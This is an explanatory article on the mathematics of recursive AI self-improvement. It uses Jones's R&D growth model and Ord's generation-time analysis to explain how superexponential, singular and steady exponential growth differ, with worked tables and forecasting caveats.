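# Superexponential AI progress from research feedback, compared with a faster steady exponential

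## Exponential, faster exponential and superexponential growth

AI companies now use their own systems for part of the research that goes into the next ones. Better systems contribute more to that research, which in turn produces better systems. Writers usually call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, whether people still do most of the work or almost none of it. They disagree about whether the resulting growth would be superexponential or exponential, though either could be very fast. If each better system raises the rate of progress further, growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last. If AI only multiplies the speed of research by a fixed factor, growth stays exponential, with a shorter doubling time.

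The idea is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design every machine that came after them. In the central passage, which Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but his argument does not depend on that date.

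The argument requires the process to repeat, with each machine designing the next, and the gains to hold up as it does. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion may not follow if improvements become harder to find or if a step in the loop runs short of an essential input. If each gain is half the size of the one before, every machine still improves on its designer, as Good said it would, but the machines' capability levels off.

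### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate g of a quantity A is its proportional rate of increase, (dA/dt)/A. If a data centre can run 200 copies of an AI system this year and 202 next year, the growth rate is 1 per cent a year. When g is constant, the doubling time of A is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 divided by g, so A doubles roughly every 70 years at 1 per cent a year and roughly every seven years at 10 per cent.

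Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, g. A quantity that goes 100, 200, 400, 800 at yearly intervals adds 100, then 200, then 400, but its growth rate stays the same because it doubles every year. The term confuses people because, in ordinary speech, adding more each year counts as accelerating. A faster exponential has a higher g that is also constant. In superexponential growth, g itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks.

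All three kinds of growth curve upward and look similar on an ordinary chart. They are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the vertical axis multiply the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so the slope of the line shows the growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, faster exponential growth as a steeper straight line, and superexponential growth as a line that keeps getting steeper.

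Superexponential growth may be temporary. As AI takes over research that people used to do, the growth rate climbs, and it may then settle at a new, higher level. Ord sketches a path from exponential growth at human speed, through a superexponential phase, to exponential growth at machine speed. On the logarithmic chart, this path is a straight line, then a curve, then a steeper straight line. During the superexponential phase, it would be hard to tell whether the curve was going to straighten.

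The shape of the growth also depends on what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating of playing strength. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating an opponent. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. A claim that AI progress is superexponential is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quantity being measured.

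### The savings account

If you put £100 in an account that pays 5 per cent a year and leave the interest in, the balance doubles about every 14 years for as long as the bank pays that rate. This is a true feedback loop, because the interest earns interest. At 15 per cent, the balance doubles about every five years, which is faster but still exponential because the doubling time stays constant.

Now suppose that a bank pays 5 per cent until the balance reaches £200, 10 per cent from £200 to £400, and 20 per cent from £400 to £800. The balance takes about 14 years to double from £100 to £200, about seven more to reach £400, and less than four more to reach £800. This account grows superexponentially because its interest rate rises with the balance. The savers at 5 and 15 per cent also reinvest all their interest, but their balances grow only exponentially because their rates stay fixed.

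The same arithmetic applies when work is reinvested. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the Oxford research institute Forethought, starts with 200 units of input that yield 20 units of output. A tenth of the output, 2 units, is reinvested, so inputs grow by 1 per cent. Later there are 400 units of input. If these yield 40, 4 units are reinvested and growth stays at 1 per cent. If they yield 80, 8 units are reinvested and growth rises to 2 per cent; if 800 units then yield 320, it reaches 4 per cent. If 400 units yielded only 30, growth would fall to 0.75 per cent, even though a tenth of the output was still reinvested.

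Feedback alone produces ordinary compound growth, and only if output keeps pace with input. A rising growth rate requires something more. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the difference with robots. If robots can build more robots, along with the tools and factories they need, output growth is "still exponential like today, but much faster", because twice as many robots with twice as many factories produce about twice as much. If the robots also invent better technology, each one becomes more productive as their number rises, and output grows superexponentially.

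AI progress has long been compared to investment. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described Good's intelligence explosion in terms of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment". Whether such an explosion occurs depends on those rates.

### Three paths

A worked example shows how far apart "superexponential" and "fast" can be. Three quantities start at the same level. Path 1 doubles every 12 months and path 2 every 4 months. Path 3 takes 12 months over its first doubling and 20 per cent less time over each later one: 12 months, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and so on. The sum of these times never passes 60 months, however many doublings one adds. Path 3 completes its nth doubling at month

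t = 60(1 − 0.8^n).

The table gives each path's level as a multiple of its starting point.

| Month | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 64 | 4.9 |
| 36 | 8 | 512 | 17 |
| 48 | 16 | 4,096 | 148 |
| 54 | 23 | 11,600 | 1,280 |
| 57.6 | 28 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 59 | 30 | 27,600 | 334,000 |

Superexponential growth has a rising growth rate, but it is not necessarily faster than a steady exponential at every date. Path 3 is below path 2 for almost the whole five years. Its growth rate overtakes path 2's at about month 42, but by then it is five doublings behind and needs another 15 months to catch up. The two paths meet at about month 57.6, after about 14.4 doublings each. Six weeks later, path 3 is twelve times as high as path 2.

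The formula for path 3 gives infinity at month 60. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model is called singular growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this; they expect the model to fail first. Not all superexponential growth is singular. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, the growth rate would rise for ever, but the measure would be finite on every date.

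### Warning time

Suppose that regulators take notice of a system when it reaches 32 times today's level, and that serious danger begins five doublings later, at 1,024 times. They would have 60 months to prepare on path 1, 20 on path 2 and 13 on path 3. On path 3 the notice also keeps getting shorter, and the next five doublings take only a little over four months. Path 2 still reaches the dangerous level first, at month 40 compared with month 54 for path 3, so on these numbers the steady exponential is the more urgent problem for anyone starting today.

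Superexponential growth also makes forecasts that assume a constant doubling time too late. An observer who has watched path 3 through three doublings, and who assumes that the latest doubling time of 7.7 months will hold, expects the 1,024-fold level at about month 83. Path 3 reaches it more than two years earlier. The same method gives the right date on path 2.

Ord expects faster progress to raise AI capabilities faster than safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding can keep up. Larger jumps between models would also leave less chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. These problems don't require superexponential growth. If AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and Ord thinks many of the dangers would still arise.

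Authors use the word "explosion" to mean different things. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses it for years of advances compressed into months or less, so a steady tenfold speed-up would qualify. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which excludes a steady speed-up of any size.

### What AI research consists of

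Much of AI research is engineering. Researchers propose changes to how a model learns, write the code, test the changes on small models and drop most of them. The rest go into a large training run, which may occupy a data centre for months, and then people test the finished model. AI agents already do some of this work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) lists writing and debugging code, proposing experiments, analysing results and reproducing published papers.

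It is harder to say how much of all AI research and development AI systems do. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a research institute's summary for policymakers, cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. Anthropic measured its own work, and there is no agreed way to measure this share. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

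*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress that can contribute to this process. AI may become able to do research tasks that it could not do before, or it may need less computing power for tasks it can already do, so that the same chips supply more research labour. The second kind of progress is like adding researchers, and without the first kind, the tasks that only people can do would eventually become a bottleneck for research.

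### Software and hardware

Better AI can come from better software or from hardware progress, which means better chips and more of them. Software here means training methods, synthetic data, ways of using a finished model and anything else that gets more out of a given stock of chips. Economists often track it as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

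*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year computing power per dollar improves by about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", the hardware stock adjusted for better algorithms. It warns that each factor is uncertain. When exponentials multiply, their growth rates add, so three steady trends together make a steeper straight line on the logarithmic chart. Effective compute can therefore rise very rapidly without its growth rate increasing.

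The software and hardware feedback loops also differ in what they require. In the software loop, better AI produces better algorithms, which produce better AI on the same chips, so nothing has to be built. Forethought separates two hardware loops: AI designing better chips, which also requires no construction, and AI making more chips, which requires factories and eventually robots. An economic feedback loop can run alongside these, with revenue from better AI paying for more chips and research.

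A speed-up in AI progress does not by itself show that AI is the cause, because many inputs are growing at once. In Burtsev's model, more computing power, money or human effort can make progress faster without changing whether improvements amplify one another. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call acceleration self-sustaining if the technology's growth rate rises as the technology improves, with outside inputs (the number of staff and the stock of chips) held fixed.

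## How research output fed back into research sets the growth rate

Whether a technology's growth rate rises or falls depends on how its present level affects the next round of progress. Economists often describe that dependence with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how much it gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p sets how strongly the level feeds back into the gains. Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p, which is 2 if p is 1, 4 if p is 2, and about 1.4 if p is one half. Ord calls this exponent r, but Forethought and others use r for the returns to research effort, which is a different number.

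Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = kA^(p − 1)

If p is 1, the growth rate is k at every level of A. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and if p is below 1, it falls. A technology with p at 0.5 still improves by a larger amount each year, but that amount is a shrinking proportion of the level already reached.

### Solving the equation

With p at 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. For any other p, dividing by A^p and integrating gives

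A(t) = A₀ [1 − (p − 1)g₀t]^(−1/(p − 1))

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. When p is below 1, the term after the minus sign is negative, so the bracket grows with time and A rises for ever at a falling rate. At p = 0 the path is a straight line, and at p = ½ it follows the square of time. Negative values of p give a path flatter than a straight line.

When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at

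t* = 1/((p − 1)g₀)

At that date the formula gives infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, and it has a finite end date for every p above 1, although a p close to 1, such as 1.01, puts the date far off.

Doubling times show the same thing without calculus. A quantity that starts a doubling with growth rate g starts the next one with growth rate 2^(p − 1) times g, because A is then twice as large. The whole doubling runs that much faster, so each doubling takes 2^−(p − 1) times as long as the last. If p is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series. When the first doubling takes T₁, they add up to

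t* = T₁ / (1 − 2^−(p − 1))

which is the same end date as before. Path 3 in the earlier comparison, where each doubling took 80 per cent as long as the last, is hyperbolic growth with p at about 1.32. The savings account whose interest rate doubled with its balance corresponds to p = 2. If its rate rose smoothly from 5 per cent at £100, the balance would reach £200 after 10 years, £400 after 15 and £800 after 17.5, and the formula would give infinity at year 20.

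The next table shows how the exponent changes a path whose first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase.

| p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1,023 years | none |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years | none |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 14 years | none |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years | none |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
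| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 years | 2 years |

The paths for p = 0.9 and p = 1.1 differ greatly in the long run, since growth keeps slowing on the first and the second reaches infinity in finite time. But the times they take to complete the first thousandfold increase differ by less than a factor of two.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate at time t is 1/((p − 1)(t* − t)), so it is inversely proportional to the time left before the end date t*. For every p above 1, the growth rate has doubled when half the time to the end date has passed, and it is ten times its starting value when nine-tenths has passed.

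### Progress with human researchers

The equation leaves open where p comes from. For that, most work on AI starts from the model of the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to earlier models in which a larger research effort permanently raised the growth rate, because the record of industrialised economies did not show this. The central equation of his alternative is

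dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The growth rate depends mostly on the other two Greek letters.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them work on the same idea and others spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, but *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) allows any positive value.

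The exponent β (beta) covers what happens as knowledge accumulates. Earlier discoveries can help, since they serve as tools for later ones, but researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first. Dividing the equation by A shows the net effect:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so β measures how fast proportional improvements get harder to find. If β is between 0 and 1, a fixed staff still makes larger absolute gains as knowledge accumulates, but those gains shrink as a proportion of A. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

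For a fixed staff, Jones's equation is the equation kA^p with p = 1 − β. Any β above zero puts p below 1, so the growth rate falls. To hold it steady, L^λ has to rise in step with A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the technology settles at a growth rate of

g = λn/β

In this model, steady exponential progress comes from steady exponential growth in the research workforce. If the workforce stops growing, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

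The best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Jones, drawing on work with Bloom and colleagues, reports that each doubling at the end of that period required 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. He puts β for chips at about 0.2. If λ is 1, each doubling of transistor density required about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. A workforce of the original size would have needed about 36 years to double the number of transistors on a 2010 chip.

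Across the American economy, the same method gives a β of about 3, again with λ at 1. Each doubling of productivity then requires eight times as many researchers. The two estimates differ widely, but both are above zero, so a fixed workforce cannot sustain exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies finding that in software and AI algorithms too, without further feedback loops, a 1 per cent improvement in the technology raises the rate of new improvements by less than 1 per cent.

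A straight line on a logarithmic chart of AI progress is weak evidence of a self-sustaining process, because companies have kept adding researchers and computing power, and Jones's model predicts a straight line from that alone. If those inputs stopped growing, the model predicts that the line would bend downwards.

### When AI supplies the research labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let C be the computing power that a company devotes to research, and let A be the efficiency of its AI software, meaning the amount of research work that one unit of computing power can support. Research labour is then

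L = CA

If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, a data centre that ran 200 of them can run 400. Ord traces this step to the computer scientists Solomonoff, in 1985, and Moravec, in 1999, who used it to model AI labour speeding up Moore's Law. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power held fixed, this is again kA^p, with

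p = 1 + λ − β

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Doubling A now makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β, and also doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. When humans do the research, doubling A has only the first effect, because better chips or crops do not directly produce more scientists.

The same condition can be stated using r, the returns to research effort. In Jones's model with a steadily growing workforce, A rises in proportion to L^(λ/β), so each doubling of research effort yields r = λ/β doublings of A. This means r > 1, λ > β and p > 1 are all the same condition, under which fully automated research would accelerate on fixed computing power.

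Although r and p cross 1 together, they measure different things. Their relation is

p − 1 = β(r − 1)

With r at 2 and β at 0.5, p is 1.5 and each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last. With r at 2 and β at 0.2, p is 1.2 and each doubling takes 87 per cent as long. It is easier to estimate r than p from records of steady growth. Dividing the growth rate of the technology by that of its research workforce gives r, which equals λ/β, but many pairs of λ and β have the same ratio and can give different values of p. An estimate of r can therefore indicate whether automated research would accelerate, but not how sharply.

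The derivation also assumes that research labour rises in exact proportion to A. This is natural if A is the efficiency of running a model, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies that can run. The assumption is less natural if A is training efficiency, because more efficient training lets a company build a more capable model on the same chips, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one replaces. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes proportionality in this case too, but calls the assumption potentially questionable.

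The model of Cunningham and colleagues can be used to relax the assumption that research labour grows in proportion to A. It adds up the routes by which A affects its own progress. One is the direct effect in Jones's equation, with an elasticity of 1 − β. The other runs through AI capabilities, and its strength is the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithms multiplied by the elasticity of research with respect to capabilities. If research labour grows as A^s instead of A, then p = 1 − β + λs, and progress accelerates only if s is greater than β/λ, or 1/r. With r at 1.25, for example, a doubling of A must raise effective research labour by more than about 74 per cent, and the increase from better capabilities could be larger or smaller than that.

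Ord adds that the model with L = CA describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. However, progress could also be slower than the model predicts, because the equation leaves out shortages of data, shortages of computing power for experiments, and research tasks that still need a person.

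### Why exact exponential growth is a knife-edge

When AI does the research and computing power is fixed, growth is exponential only if λ equals β exactly, which economists call a knife-edge case. If λ is even slightly larger, the growth rate rises without limit, and if it is slightly smaller, the growth rate falls towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the same three cases by the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to the existing level, which is p in this simple model.

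In Jones's model, a human research workforce growing at rate n produces steady exponential growth for any positive β, not just at a knife-edge value. If technology temporarily grows faster than λn/β, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can offset, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than that, the growing workforce more than offsets the added difficulty, and growth speeds up.

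One could object that Jones has only moved the knife-edge assumption into the equation for population, whose growth must be exactly proportional to its size to be exponential. Jones answers that reproduction does work this way, since one cell becomes two and two become four, whereas there is no comparable reason for new ideas to arise in exact proportion to existing ones.

A steady exponential is possible with AI researchers too, if something outside the software loop keeps growing. Suppose that computing power grows at a constant rate c and that λ is less than β. The growth rate of software then settles at

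g = λc/(β − λ)

If the number of human researchers grew at the same rate c, the growth rate would be λc/β. With AI researchers, growth is faster by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8. This growth is still a steady exponential, though people may mistake it for an explosion. Every software gain adds research labour, which produces further gains, but each round is smaller than the last and the total is finite. Growth can be very rapid, but it fades if computing power stops growing.

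As r approaches 1, the multiplier 1/(1 − r) rises without limit, and above 1 no steady growth path exists. Jones finds the same threshold in a model where machines take over a share α (alpha) of research tasks and the economy pays for the machines out of its output. The growth rate is n/(β − α), so automation raises it, and growth becomes explosive once α reaches β. If β were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research tasks would be enough. Jones doubts that this account is complete, since computers, lasers and the internet have automated parts of research for decades without raising American growth rates. Growth might have slowed without them, but we can't tell from the historical record.

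### A doubling that starts at 4.5 months

The supplementary material of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* applies this equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues assume full automation and fixed computing power. These values give λ − β = 0.39, so p is 1.39. The value of r is also 1.39, but only because β happens to be almost exactly 1.

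Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

| Doublings completed | Software quality | Months elapsed | Pace relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
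| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 16.8 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

The pace of progress reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months. A year of progress at the original speed then takes about five weeks. By the ninth doubling, at 17.3 months, software quality has risen 512-fold. A steady exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months would have raised it about 14-fold in the same period.

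If the equation held throughout, it would give infinity at about month 19, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues do not believe this will happen. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware has a maximum speed, and economists have tested equations of this kind mainly against growth of a few per cent a year. The early rows of the table are more credible than the late ones because they require less extrapolation.

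Using 4.5 months also means the first fully automated doubling starts at the pace of recent, largely human research. The example includes no jump in speed when research is automated, although Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such a jump would shorten the times in every row of the table, while a shortage of computing power for experiments, which the calculation leaves out, would lengthen them.

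The value of λ is more doubtful. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, so they would have to help one another more than they get in one another's way. Ord's version of the model rules this out by capping λ at 1. Suppose the data determine r well but λ and β poorly. With r still at 1.39 and λ at the conventional value of 1, β would be 0.72, p would be 1.28, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17. But if λ were 1 and β really were 1.01, p would be 0.99 and progress would be almost exactly the steady exponential, slowing very slightly with each doubling.

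### Superexponential growth without an end date

In all these examples, growth that is faster than exponential is also singular. This is a feature of powers of A, and nothing about research guarantees that progress follows an exact power. Ord therefore replaces kA^p with an unspecified function:

dA/dt = f(A)

His test for a finite end date adds up the time taken by each small gain. At level A, progress runs at a speed of f(A), so a gain of dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is

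t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite number, the growth is singular. If it diverges, A stays finite at every date. Ord also requires f(A) to stay positive throughout, since progress would otherwise stop. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges when p is above 1 and diverges when p is 1 or less, which matches the solutions above.

Between these cases lies

dA/dt = A log A

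The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is superexponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) diverges, so A stays finite at every date. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, then A goes to 100, 10,000, 100 million and 10 million billion in the first four years. After ten years it has more than a thousand digits.

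A log A growth differs from hyperbolic growth in how fast the doubling times shrink. With a power above 1, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, as on path 3. With A log A, each doubling only adds the same amount to the growth rate, so the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit. A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to produce a finite end date, even if it approaches zero.

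Ord's appendix gives the growth that results from many choices of f(A). A few of them show how the types fit together.

| f(A) | How A grows over time | Finite end date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | as the square of time | no |
| A | exponentially | no |
| A log A | as a double exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | singular, but faster than any hyperbola on the way | yes |
| A² | hyperbolically | yes |
| e^A | singular, and slower than any hyperbola until the last moment | yes |

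Research could follow A log A if A and log A had separate causes. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the technological singularity, made the same argument earlier. He preferred this form to a power above 1 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord notes that any duplicated effort, or any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow range. He would consider the case minor if research responded instantly to each improvement, but delays in the loop make this kind of growth much more likely.

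The case also shows that measuring p at one level of A cannot establish a finite end date. When dA/dt = A log A, the local value of p, meaning the percentage rise in dA/dt for a 1 per cent rise in A, is 1 + 1/log A with natural logarithms. This is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows, from about 1.14 when A is 1,000 to 1.07 when A is a million. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that elasticities may change, so acceleration may not last. A value above 1 today supports a forecast that the next few doublings will get shorter, but a finite end date depends on f(A) at every higher level, including levels that no AI system has reached.

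Suppose an analyst tracked the system whose logarithm doubles every year, measured its local exponent correctly, and assumed the exponent would stay constant. The hyperbolic formula would put the end date about 1.4 years ahead. If the analyst measured again in any later year, the formula would still put the end date about 1.4 years ahead, even though the system would be far more advanced.

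## How the time taken by each round of improvement limits growth

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every improvement speeds up research immediately, but real improvements take longer to have an effect. AI researchers who find a better training method have to test it, train a new model with it and put that model to work before the method helps with further research. In August 2026, Ord argued that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible. He calls the length of one round of improvement the generation time. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from one birth, infection or fission to the ones it causes.

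Ord gives the everyday example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so the sound gets louder each time it goes round the loop. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, and a smooth equation describes the increase well enough for most purposes. Many rounds of AI improvement last months or years, so the steps may matter.

His model therefore tracks both A_n, the level of the technology after n rounds, and T_n, the time the nth round takes. A changes only when a round ends, and later rounds may be shorter than earlier ones.

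### Ten rounds in place of a smooth curve

The equation dA/dt = A² describes hyperbolic growth with p = 2. If A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives the same end time and recalls his surprise that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

Now suppose that research proceeds in rounds lasting 0.1 units of time, and that researchers in each round have only the technology that existed when it began. Each round then adds 0.1 × A² to A. The first round raises A from 1 to 1.1, the second to 1.221, and after ten rounds, at t = 1, A is only about 6.1.

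With shorter rounds, A gets further by t = 1, but it is still finite. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth.

| Rounds between t = 0 and t = 1 | A at t = 1 when dA/dt = A | A at t = 1 when dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.717 | 193 |
| Continuous | 2.718 | infinite |

The middle column shows compound interest at 100 per cent a year. Adding the interest once a year turns £1 into £2 after a year, adding it daily gives £2.71, and no schedule gives more than £2.72. At 5 per cent, switching from yearly to daily compounding earns an extra 13 pence on £100. But when the interest rate rises with the balance, as in the right-hand column, the balance at t = 1 grows without limit as compounding becomes more frequent. It becomes infinite only if interest is compounded infinitely often before that date.

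The ten-round path still grows quickly after t = 1. If the rounds stay the same length, A reaches about 400 at t = 1.4, 16,000 at 1.5, 26 million at 1.6 and 70 trillion at 1.7. From then on, the number of digits roughly doubles with every round. This growth is superexponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Among smooth equations, that combination occurred only in a narrow range of cases, such as A log A. Ord shows that it is the usual result when rounds have a fixed length, because any rule whose gains rise more than in proportion to A produces it.

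### Ord's theorem

Rounds can also get shorter, which makes singular growth possible again. By Ord's theorem, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the sum of the gains grows without limit.

Growth is singular exactly when the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to a finite starting level, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many rounds take place. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds end before the date given by the sum of the generation times, and their gains take A past every finite level before then.

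Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if the generation time approaches zero fast enough. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take 2 units of time in total. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, and neither do the doubling times in A log A growth, though the first million of these rounds take only about 14.4 units.

If rounds shorten too slowly, larger gains per round cannot make growth singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In the first, the nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, the first four rounds take it to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 2.1 units of time, but the growth is not singular. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular and reaches infinity after about 100.6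 units of time, although one unit before the end A has risen by only about 460.

The theorem therefore classifies growth by what happens over infinitely many rounds, so a process it classes as non-singular can still be far more dangerous in its first few rounds than a singular one. The mathematics is hard to dispute, but there is room to disagree about how well AI research fits the model and how short its rounds can become.

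### Generation time and doubling time

Doubling time combines the length of a round with the amount gained in it. For the nth round, Ord defines it as

D_n = T_n / log₂(A_n / A_(n−1))

A one-second round that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it.

Suppose that every round takes six months, and that successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are then 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and about three weeks, and after two years A is 32,768 times its starting level. This growth is superexponential, but A never reaches infinity because there are only two rounds a year. Adding up the doubling times (6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on) would wrongly predict infinity at month 12, because that sum counts each doubling time once, while the second round contains two doublings of 3 months and the third contains four of 1.5 months.

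A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is a sign of superexponential growth, but only the generation time shows whether growth could be singular. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times. He is most interested in two stages of training: pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and the later stage in which it practises tasks whose answers a computer can check.

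### Computers that design faster computers

In some early models of an intelligence explosion, the rounds get shorter. Ord describes one that Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years, and then AI takes over the research behind these doublings. The first doubling after that still takes two years. The AI researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years. Since each round doubles the speed, the gains have no limit, and both of Ord's conditions hold. Each round in this model is exactly one doubling, so generation time and doubling time are the same.

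In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) models computer speed V as a function of W, which he calls world knowledge. Each unit added to W multiplies V by the same factor, so V = e^W in suitable units. If a constant number of people do the research, W rises at a steady rate and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If computers do the research instead, W rises at a rate proportional to V. With the constants set to 1, the chain rule gives dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V², the equation in the ten-round example.

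According to Ord, Moravec then found that the argument can hold even if speed rises more slowly than exponentially from one generation of machines to the next. Suppose the first round takes two years. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, under 3 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, although a thousand rounds still take only 15 years. The dividing line between a finite and an infinite total is just above n, at roughly n log n log log n and so on.

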